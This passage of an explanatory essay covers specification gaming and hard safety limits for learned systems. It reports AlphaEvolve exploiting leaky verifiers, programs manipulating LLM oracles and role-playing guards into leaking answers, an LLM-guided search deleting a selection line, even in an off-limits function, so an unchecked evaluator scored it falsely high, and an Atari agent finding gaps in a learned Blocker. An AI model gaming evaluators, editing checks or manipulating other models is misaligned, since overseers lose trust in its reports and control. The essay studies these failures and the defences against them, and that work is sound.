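If $p$ is one half, a single test misses the organism half the time, and five tests miss it only about 3% of the time. If $p$ is one tenth, five tests still miss it 59% of the time, though the organism also gains less from the task. More testing therefore shifts the problem to rarer behaviour but doesn't remove it. Ofria finally fixed it without relying on the isolated test, by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

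A test can also be too regular. In one experiment, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune rewarded simulated agents for eating food and punished them for eating poison. They changed which objects were edible every generation, so each agent had to learn which ones to eat within its own lifetime. Some networks evolved to score highly while ignoring nearly all their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so an agent could avoid mistakes by eating every other item. Putting the items in random order solved the problem.

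### Hide-and-seek

In all these experiments the gap was there from the first generation. When systems train against each other, a gap may become useful only after an opponent has changed its behaviour. OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) demonstrated this in simulated hide-and-seek. Hiders and seekers trained against each other in a world with movable boxes and ramps. They received no reward for handling objects or exploring, so their use of the objects came from the competition.

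At first the seekers crudely chased the hiders, who ran away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders started moving objects to make shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to move ramps and use them to get over the obstacles. The hiders developed a defence against the ramps, and the seekers then used a ramp to climb onto a box and "surfed" the box to the shelter. As many as six distinct strategies appeared, each pressuring the other side to find the next, and the progression depended on large-scale training.

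Box surfing is hard to classify. It depends on a quirk of the simulated physics, since a person standing on a crate can't drive it across a floor, but it broke no rule of the game and helped the seekers find the hiders, as they were meant to. However it is classified, its late appearance shows why such an environment is hard to certify. An inspector who watched the agents after 50 million episodes would have seen them build shelters but not surf. The simulator already allowed surfing, but the seekers had not yet learned to use ramps.

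### Search with a language model inside

Most of the cases so far come from older methods that change candidates blindly. In more recent systems, a language model proposes the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses this approach to evolve computer programs. A language model writes modified versions of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each version. Each run has the narrow goal of raising one score on one problem or a family of related problems, but the language model is general-purpose.

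According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), a team that included Javier Gómez-Serrano tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23 and equalled it on 36, leaving eight where it fell short. However, the team's own paper, *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), also describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the problem setup instead of finding genuine solutions.

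One source of trouble was a "leaky verifier". Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check only finitely many points. If it checks $0, 1/N, 2/N$ and so on, the function $\cos(2\pi N x)$ would pass because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it falls to $-1$ halfway between them and is negative about half the time. A mathematician would be unlikely to submit that function by accident, but a search whose score improves with dips between the grid points will move towards them.

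Their clearest case concerns triangles in graphs. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of the pairs. Let $\rho$ be the share of possible edges that are present, and let $C(\rho)$ be the smallest share of possible triangles that a very large graph with that many edges can have. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already found the exact curve, and the team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could reproduce it. They asked it for 100 lists of numbers, each describing a graph, without telling it what the problem was. Each graph corresponded to a point $(\rho_i, t_i)$, where $\rho_i$ was its edge share and $t_i$ its triangle share. The scoring program connected the points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area underneath.

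AlphaEvolve achieved an area smaller than the area under the true curve, which is impossible for a valid answer. The true curve is made of arcs that bulge upwards between sharp corners, so a straight line between two neighbouring corners runs below the arc. For example, $C(1/2)=0$ and $C(2/3)=2/9$, and halfway between them, at $\rho=7/12$, the straight line is at about 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives about 0.119. No graph has the values on the line between the corners. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the straight lines between them cut off as much of the bulges as it could.

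The repair used two facts. The minimum share of triangles never falls as edges are added, and it can't rise more than three times as fast as the share of edges. Each submitted graph therefore gives a ceiling for the whole curve:

$$u_i(\rho)=\begin{cases} t_i & \text{if } \rho\le\rho_i,\\ t_i+3(\rho-\rho_i) & \text{if } \rho>\rho_i.\end{cases}$$

The new score was the area under the lowest of these ceilings. Since the true curve lies below every ceiling, no set of valid graphs can score better than the true curve. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve. This repair is stronger than Sims's or Cheney's because a proof rules out the whole class of exploit, provided the evaluator computes $\rho_i$ and $t_i$ correctly. Such proofs are easier to find in pure mathematics than for a simulated robot.

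For other problems, the team added safeguards in advance. In one, the goal was to find cylinders that all touch each other, and the system could have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders that met very far away. The evaluator therefore required every contact to lie inside a cube of fixed size.

### When the evaluator is itself a language model

Georgiev and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the evolved programs could question other language models. In the first, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could pay to learn the function's value at a point, or pay more to question an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and had instructions never to reveal it. Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones phrased their questions so that the oracle would state the function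 while explaining its answer. Eventually, the best programs were competing on how quickly they could get it to do this.

The team then limited the oracle to "yes" or "no". Such an answer carries at most one bit of information, so the oracle could no longer give away a formula in one reply. Unlike the earlier instruction not to reveal the function, this limit did not depend on the oracle following it. The oracle's answers were still often wrong, and the resulting programs were less reliable than the team had hoped.

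The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards, some of whom might lie, and three doors with prizes of \$0, \$100 and \$110. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would win \$110 every time if the guards reasoned correctly. But cheap language models played the guards, and the convoluted questions confused them, so the strategy earned only \$83 on average. Simpler wording raised this to \$94. The language model inside AlphaEvolve then proposed attacking the guards' role-playing instructions instead of solving the puzzle. Questions written to make the guards drop their roles eventually earned the full \$110.

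Random changes to a program's text would almost never produce a persuasive English sentence. The idea of manipulating another model probably came from the language model's training, since nothing in a puzzle about doors and guards suggests it. A search on a narrow task can therefore draw on knowledge from well outside that task, which makes its strategies harder for a designer to anticipate.

### Missing checks in the evaluator

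Gergely Bérczi, a geometer, used AlphaEvolve to study a procedure that removes the sharp or self-crossing points of a geometric shape through repeated small changes. To show that such a procedure ends, mathematicians look for a ranking function, a quantity computed from the shape that keeps going down. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) reports that the first few runs produced functions that exploited signals of elapsed time left in the data, such as the number of certain components created so far. A quantity that only tracks the number of steps can be made to fall every time, but it doesn't measure anything about the shape. Bérczi restricted the inputs and added a test that identical inputs give identical outputs.

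In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) describes running about ten experiments on each of three problems and closing loopholes between runs. He says that without a well-shaped score, such searches tend to stagnate or exploit loopholes. Building the evaluator therefore took repeated work, even though he could inspect the results and had no deadline set by a machine in operation.

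*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed record of a missing check. A language model stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, for every token (a word or piece of a word) it has read. With long texts, the cache can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy is a rule for choosing which entries to discard. Poudel, Wu and colleagues searched for better policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source program in the same family as AlphaEvolve. They scored each policy by how well a model performed on a set of long-text tasks after eviction.

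Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache, almost matching the model's 95.7 with the whole cache. The team thought this suspicious, checked which tokens the policies kept, and found they kept all of them. One line of the code was supposed to rearrange the tokens so that the $k$ most important came last, and then return only those $k$. The language model had deleted the part that selected the last $k$, so the function returned every index. The evaluator never compared the length of the list with the memory budget. With the line restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the policy the team recommends.

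The second failure came in a later run with 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073 the best program was a genuine policy that scored 90.7, about half a point below the team's own. By iteration 1,264 a program scoring 95.6 had replaced it. This program had made the same cut, this time in a function marked off-limits by comments in the file. The prompt did not mention these markers, and the software that applied the language model's edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. Poudel and colleagues describe the rule as "documentary, not enforced". They recommend stating the rule in the prompt and having the software reject any edit outside the permitted region.

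This case and the triangle problem qualify the earlier point that scores tend to hide specification gaming. Here the teams could detect the exploit from the scores because they knew a limit that no legitimate answer should beat or even approach. Poudel and colleagues knew how the model performed with its full cache, and Georgiev and colleagues had Razborov's theorem. When no limit is known, a false record can look like a real discovery until somebody checks the answer by other means.

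### What the environments contained

The collection by Lehman and colleagues is good evidence that exploits happen in many kinds of environment and that experts fail to foresee them, but it can't show how often they happen. Lehman and colleagues gathered the anecdotes by asking for surprises on mailing lists, so researchers whose experiments ran as planned had nothing to send, and they then picked the best ones. Not all of the 32 published anecdotes are exploits. In one, a team got a program that seemed too short to do its job, suspected a bug, tested it on every possible case and found it correct. On the other hand, Lehman and colleagues say that researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix it and leave it out of the published paper.

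The newer work doesn't establish how often systems cheat either. Georgiev and colleagues report on all 67 problems, including the ones they tried only briefly, but don't count how many involved cheating. Two of the four runs in the cache study did, but both exploited the same missing check, so they are closer to one fault than to two.

Hardly any of these exploits had an effect outside its experiment. The swimmers and vibrating robots existed only in simulation, the Q\*bert player collected worthless points, and Thompson's circuit depended on the laboratory's temperature but changed nothing in the laboratory. The tic-tac-toe network crashed other students' programs, but the only harm was a lost match. In the cache study, the team lost computing time and the search dropped a good policy. Restricted environments confined the systems' *effects* well in these cases, though most of the systems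 had little within reach to damage.

The same environments were much worse at confining *strategies*. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In one version, the experimenters removed the arm's command to open and close its gripper, expecting it to push the box about clumsily. The search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the gripper open and ended up held inside. The arm could still grip the box without the command for doing so.

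A designer who only needs a system's effects to stay inside the test environment can tolerate strange strategies. If a simulated robot drifts across the floor by vibrating, the experiment is spoiled but nobody is hurt. The strategies start to matter when someone uses the result of the search outside the environment. Many exploits would fail there, because a real floor doesn't push a robot upwards when the robot sinks into it. Feldt's brake is more worrying, because the program would have applied its enormous force to a real aircraft.

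Some solutions found by such searches are used outside experiments. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Google had used a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve across its data centres for over a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. The company also says that a change AlphaEvolve proposed to an arithmetic circuit had to pass robust verification. It considers the scheduling code's readability an advantage because engineers can interpret and debug the code. Thompson could not have checked his circuit by reading its diagram, because the diagram left out part of what made the circuit work.

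## Hard limits built around a learned component

Engineers who can't check a learned policy can constrain it with a short piece of conventional code that they can check. The policy selects an action, and the code can block it before it is carried out. The code only has to rule out dangerous actions, which is usually much easier than finding good ones.

The same arrangement can protect people when a human controller fails. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio. An automatic system, which needed no information about why the plane was diving, calculated that it was about to hit the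 ground. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the plane less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### A monitor, a switch and a backup

Engineers call this *runtime assurance*, because the checking happens while the system runs. One common version, the Simplex design, pairs a primary controller, which can be as complicated as its makers like, with a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. A monitor predicts the state that the primary controller's next action would lead to. If that state is safe, the action goes through unchanged, and if it isn't, the backup's action replaces it. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, in slightly different notation, as

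$$u_{\text{act}}(x)=\begin{cases}u_{\text{des}}(x) & \text{if } \phi(x,u_{\text{des}})\in C_S,\\ u_{\text{b}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $u_{\text{des}}$ is the proposed action, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup's action and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the action the machine takes. The function $\phi$ predicts the state one time step later, and $C_S$ is the set of safe states.

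A state counts as safe, and so belongs in $C_S$, only if the machine can stay within its safety limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but its state is unsafe because no controller can stop it from doing so. The monitor therefore has to step in while the backup can still prevent a failure.

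The main advantage is that the proof covers only the monitor and the backup. Engineers can retrain or replace the primary controller without repeating it, which would suit a system like the chiller controller, whose networks changed every night. Testing alone can provide little assurance that failures are as rare as aviation standards describe. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller is that reliable would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Still, Hobbs and colleagues present runtime assurance as a way to add confidence, and they also want some evidence that the primary controller is safe.

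### A braking rule on a wet road

Suppose a learned policy drives a car, and a monitor lets it carry on only if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}+vt<d,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a$ is how quickly the brakes slow the car, $t$ is the delay before they act and $d$ is the free distance ahead. Otherwise the backup brakes hard. The first term is the distance the car covers while braking, and the second is the distance it covers during the delay. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $a=5$ m/s² and $t=0.5$ s, the car needs $40+10=50$ metres.

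On a wet road the brakes may manage only 2.5 m/s². The car then needs $80+10=90$ metres, but the monitor still assumes 5 m/s² and waits until 50 metres remain. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes act, and after another 40 metres it hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{20^2-2\times2.5\times40}\approx14\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 51 km/h. The code has no bug, and the proof remains valid for a dry road. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that guarantees derived from a model lapse when the real machine departs significantly from it. Their remedy is a model that allows a range of behaviour, with a proof that covers all of it. For the car, that means assuming the worst braking the road could give, and somebody has to know what that is. Ice would be worse than rain.

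A faulty sensor can cause a similar failure. If the speedometer reads 18 m/s when the true speed is 20, the monitor calculates that the car needs 41.4 metres to stop. It therefore brakes 8.6 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s even on a dry road.

The rule also assumes a stationary obstacle, but two cars heading towards each other, each with a stopping distance of 50 metres, would need to start braking at least 100 metres apart. It treats hard braking as safe, which is doubtful with a lorry close behind. A designer can add a term to the rule for each such case, or keep the car off roads where it arises, but only if they have anticipated it.

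Limits on single actions also fail to prevent harm that builds up from actions that are each acceptable. For example, an automated insulin pump gives doses to a person with diabetes according to a glucose sensor, and its software might allow at most 0.2 units every five minutes. If the sensor sticks at a high reading, the pump could deliver 2.4 units in an hour without exceeding the cap, and insulin keeps working for hours. A second limit, on the total over several hours, would reduce this risk even with a broken sensor, because the pump can count what it has already delivered.

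### Computing a shield from a rule

Someone has to work out by hand when the car should brake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that automates this step. The program takes a safety rule and a rough model of the environment and produces a *shield*, a separate component that checks each proposed action against the rule and replaces unsafe ones.

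The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litres flow out and, when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner is meant to keep the heating bill down.

The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres while nothing flows out, so a tank at 94 litres could reach its limit. When the water gets low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, because once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, in which 3 litres could drain away.

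To find these numbers, the program turns the rule and the model into a game. In each round the environment makes any move the model allows, and the system answers with an action. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The game for the tank has 602 states, and the program finds every state from which the system can keep playing forever without losing, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead to one of those states. The calculation takes less than a second.

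Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the rule and blocks an action only if, under the model, that action could lead to a violation. A shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or overrule the learner's bad choices. In the second arrangement, the shield must stay in place after training, because the learner may still propose blocked actions even if it was penalized for them. Without a penalty, training does not discourage those proposals at all.

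The proof covers only environments that fit the model, so the game counts any behaviour the model rules out as a win for the system. Suppose the tank springs a leak and empties faster than 1 litre per second. When the readings contradict the model, the game moves to a state in which the system has already won, and a shield that follows the construction literally will then allow any action. An engineer would want an alarm and a fallback at that point, and would have to add them separately.

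### Proving things about the network itself

Engineers can sometimes prove properties of the learned component itself, an approach known as *formal verification*. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary), or a weak or strong turn left or right. A strong turn is 3 degrees per second. An earlier version looked up the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks that could replace the table using less than three megabytes.

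Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the networks accept any value in a continuous range, so a fault can lie between the tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that searches the range for any input that violates a stated property. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for every input in the range.

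Each network contains 300 nodes that compute $\max(0,x)$, so each node either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once we know which of these each node does, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which standard software can solve. But 300 nodes allow $2^{300}$ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. To avoid trying them all, the program temporarily allows a node's output to differ from $\max(0,x)$, then repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same node five times. Often, after it had split on about a tenth of the nodes, the bounds it had calculated on the nodes' values determined which case applied to each of the others.

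The team tested ten properties. Most of them also restrict the angles and speeds of the two aircraft.

| Situation | Required behaviour | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much slower intruder, at least 55,948 ft away | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| Same | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples in 35 |
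| Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft ahead, approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| Intruder 250–400 ft away, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder 12,000–62,000 ft away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
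| Large vertical separation, last advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Counterexample |
| Intruder 2,000–7,000 ft away, last advice weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder 36,000–60,760 ft away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The program checked 171 pairs of a property and a network. It proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five. Thirty-five of the counterexamples concern the second property. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The team may well be right, but it changed its mind about the specification after seeing the result. The remaining counterexample was a real fault, in which the network's output differed from the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown signs of this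 fault, and the team planned to retrain the network.

The proved properties are narrower than they may sound. In the third row, both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more and almost straight at each other. They close the last 1,800 feet in under a second, and in that time even a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees. The property is a sensible check that the network doesn't classify a head-on approach as safe, but it can't show that the advice would come in time. Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the advice avoids collisions. They suggest combining their method with earlier work that looked for collision-free regions in a table-based version of the system.

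They also tested whether small changes to the input could alter the advice, using five arbitrary inputs to one network. For three of them, they proved that no change of up to 0.1 in any input value would alter the advice. In the other two cases, a change of 0.05 was enough. Each proof covers only inputs close to the one tested, and the team managed the equivalent proof for all inputs at once only on small networks. The program also used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed, with checks on the build-up of rounding error, and the team acknowledges that these checks don't strictly guarantee a correct answer.

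Network size is the main obstacle to using this method more widely. The problem is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method can increase very rapidly as networks grow. Checking the first property alone took about 110 hours in total for the 41 networks on which the program finished. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to the convolutional networks common in image recognition, still cites ACAS Xu as evidence that the method could work on real networks.

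### Limits in working cooling systems

Data centres provide some of the better field evidence for hard limits. Google's first AI cooling system, from 2016, only made recommendations, and people decided whether to follow them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40% of cooling energy. However, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

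Gamble and Gao report that the operators found the recommendations useful but laborious to carry out. In 2018 Google therefore let the system act directly, and two checks took over part of the operators' work. The software in the cloud checks each action against a list of safety constraints that the operators wrote, and the data centre's control system then checks it against its own constraints. The second check resembles a Simplex monitor because it doesn't depend on how the networks arrived at the action. Savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Google measured them against the centres' past performance, which is a weaker comparison than the alternating days in the chiller trials.

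The chiller controller that Luo and colleagues tested used the same learned networks to predict energy use and to filter out actions likely to overheat the water. If the networks were wrong about an unusual day, the energy estimate and the temperature filter could fail together. The building's own safety checks were especially valuable because they did not depend on the networks.

Other companies and researchers have used similar arrangements. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a learned policy for airflow that works within a fixed range of permitted temperature and humidity. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports a method that first imitates existing control and then corrects unsafe actions before they take effect. The method produced far fewer temperature violations than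 penalising the learner for them, and still saved substantial power. But the review finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

These results show that a learned controller can save energy while respecting its limits. They provide less evidence about the limits themselves, because a trial barely tests a safeguard that rarely has to act.

### A limit that was itself learned

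The rules so far involve a few measurable quantities, such as speed, distance and litres of water, but many dangers are harder to write down as rules. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried having a person demonstrate the rule instead.

In one experiment, a person watched a reinforcement learning agent play an Atari game, slowed to human speed, for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would lead to what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it meant shooting one's own defensive barriers. The researchers then trained a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking for the rest of the training. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, whereas agents without oversight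 had more than 10,000 in each. The Pong Blocker even worked on an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe there was losing a life on the first level, but dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of that level, where it earned more points than on the next one. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed because that position looked different from the examples in its training data.

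The team then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training examples, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The final rate was about one death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight. That is a large improvement for a game, but the aim had been zero deaths. The agent found the gaps in the Blocker through random exploration.

The experiment also shows why someone can't remove a limit once an agent is trained. In a comparison, the team let the agent cause catastrophes but penalized it heavily each time, and it never stopped completely. In Pong, the agent kept learning and gradually forgot how bad the forbidden zone was. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. When the team switched off learning and removed the randomness from its choices,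 its attempts fell to zero.

Human labour limits the method too. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But the agent in Pong blundered often. If it had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ would have been around 100,000 and the same job would have taken about 110 days. So a fairly safe system is much more expensive to protect in this way than a clumsy one, because the person hardly ever sees the event that the Blocker must learn to stop.

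A learned Blocker also loses much of the Simplex design's appeal, because nobody can prove much about it by reading it and the agent it guards may search out its mistakes. But Saunders and colleagues argue that hand-written checks don't scale to complex settings where accidents take many forms. Hard limits seem most dependable when the danger depends on a few quantities that a machine can measure.

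### The cost of caution

Experiments with shields found little evidence that hard limits make a system timid, as people sometimes object. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most cases learned faster. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest the shield made no difference to performance. Saunders and colleagues likewise saw no sign that the Blocker harmed learning.

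Design details affected how well the agents performed. In the larger grid world, only one version found the best route. In that version, the agent offered the shield three ranked choices instead of one and received no penalty when the shield overruled it. With penalties or a single choice, shielded agents took a worse route.

These were also favourable conditions. For the grid worlds, Alshiekh and colleagues gave the shield an exact model, so it needed no margin for error. Real limits need a margin, which is likely to cause most of the loss in performance. The car with 50 metres of free road can travel at up to 20 m/s if its monitor is set for dry-road braking. If the monitor is always set for 2.5 m/s², to be safe in the rain, the top speed falls to about 14.6 m/s, and the car drives 27% slower on dry days for no benefit. A monitor that could reliably detect a wet road would recover most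 of that speed, but it would need another sensor that can fail. Google accepted a similar loss when it restricted its cooling system to a narrower operating range, though Gamble and Gao don't say how much this reduced the energy savings.

Part of the objection is that rules about braking distance don't require the car to get anywhere, so a car that never moves satisfies all of them. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors for cars mainly make local checks, such as whether the next manoeuvre is free of collisions and stays on the road. Its framework checks whether a command still leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints within the remaining budget and without entering restricted areas. This would catch some overcautious decisions, but the monitor would have to predict much further ahead than the few seconds a car needs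 to stop.

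## Machines confined to a place: guarded robots and cars with a limited operating area

A car's monitor protects people only in the situations its designer thought of, such as a wet road or an oncoming lorry. Operators can also keep a machine out of most situations. A factory puts its robot behind a fence, and a driverless taxi company limits its cars to certain streets and weather.

### Robots behind fences

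A fence works whatever program the robot runs, and an inspector can check it by walking round it. The difficulty is that people have to go inside to clear jams, repair the arm or teach it a new movement. The gate therefore has an *interlock*, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Where a fence would get in the way, a light curtain stops the robot when someone breaks one of its beams. The curtain has to stand far enough away for the robot to stop before the person arrives:

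$$d\ge v\,(t_{\text{sense}}+t_{\text{stop}}).$$

If the sensor takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the arm takes another 0.5 seconds to stop, a person walking at $v=1.6$ m/s covers a distance $d$ of about 0.96 metres before the arm stops. A heavily loaded arm takes longer to stop, so the engineer has to calculate $d$ for the heaviest load.

An interlock does not protect a person already inside when a colleague closes the gate and restarts the robot, so repair crews lock the power off. Teaching a robot usually requires it to move, so workers instead rely on a low speed and a handheld switch that stops the arm if they let go.

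Barriers that protect people outside a robot's area can also endanger someone inside it, because the robot can crush that person against the barrier. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes the death in 1984 of a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience, whom a robot trapped against a steel safety bar.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea from 2009 to 2019, about 34 a year. Manufacturers had 355 of these accidents and use 89% of the industrial robots, so they had roughly three times as many accidents per robot as other sectors. These figures don't measure accidents per hour of work near a robot. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites injury analyses by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. In those analyses, severe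 finger injuries, including amputations, are common in incidents with stationary robots, often because the machine pinched or pinned the worker. An intact, closed fence would keep fingers out of reach, so in many of these cases the guard was probably open or missing, or the job required the worker to go past it.

Some robots work beside people without a fence and rely on low speed and limited force for safety. Halving the speed of an arm cuts its energy of motion to a quarter. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers this arrangement more fully than before. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the changes include two classes of robot with different safety requirements, a test of the maximum force for the first class, and cybersecurity requirements. Unlike a steel fence, a speed limit set in software depends on protection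 against someone changing it.

The standard's second part covers the design of the whole installation, including safeguards and risk assessment, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. The revision also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", according to IDEC, a maker of automation equipment. The new wording makes sense because even a slow, low-force arm becomes dangerous if it is holding a knife.

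### Where a driverless car may go

A car's *operating domain* is the set of places and conditions in which its makers designed the automation to work. J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, calls this the "operational design domain". The domain can include road types, speeds, weather and time of day. The standard also sorts automation into levels. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. At Level 4 the car does all the driving without supervision, but only inside its domain. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere, do not exist yet, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

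A driverless taxi company can keep its cars within their operating limits fairly strictly because it owns them and chooses their routes. Waymo, for example, can refuse trips outside its mapped area and keep cars away from places that heavy rain might flood. If a car can't continue, it is supposed to bring itself to a safe stop. The software can also send a question about the scene to a human remote assistant, but it keeps control of the driving.

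A safe stop is harder to define for a car than for a robot in a cage, because a stationary car may block an ambulance even if it hits nobody. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock (IBTimes UK, *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, 2026).

A fence contains a robot whether or not the robot detects it. The edge of a car's mapped area is nearly as dependable, because the company can keep the car off a street by leaving that street out of the map. But a lane inside the mapped area may be flooded, or a road crew may have closed it an hour ago, and the car then has to recognise for itself that it must not enter.

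### Assistance that a driver can switch on outside its domain

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control with automatic steering, which Tesla calls Autosteer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in its investigation of Autopilot. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that NHTSA set aside more than half of them because there was too little data, Autopilot was off, someone else was at fault or the crash wasn't relevant. NHTSA found that in 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla had struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path.

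The regulator, NHTSA, concluded that Autopilot did too little to make sure drivers were still paying attention, given that they could use it on roads and in situations it could not handle. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

Without mileage data, the 956 crashes don't show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving. But NHTSA based its case on how the crashes happened, and a list of crashes is good evidence of that.

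In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot. According to Teslarati, a news site about the company, the update added checks when drivers switch on Autosteer and when they use it away from controlled-access highways, and it suspends drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. The update therefore tightened supervision but did not confine Autosteer to those highways.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 because of the recall (*EA22002 Close Resume*). The same day, it opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate (*RQ24009 Open Resume*).

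The regulator then turned to a more ambitious Tesla system, Full Self-Driving, which also needs a supervising driver. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in March 2026 the agency moved an inquiry covering about 3.2 million vehicles to the stage that usually comes before a recall. The agency is concerned that the system may not detect when glare or dust has impaired its cameras, and so may not warn the driver in time. NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. A driver can't take over at the edge of the operating domain if the car doesn't signal that it has crossed it.

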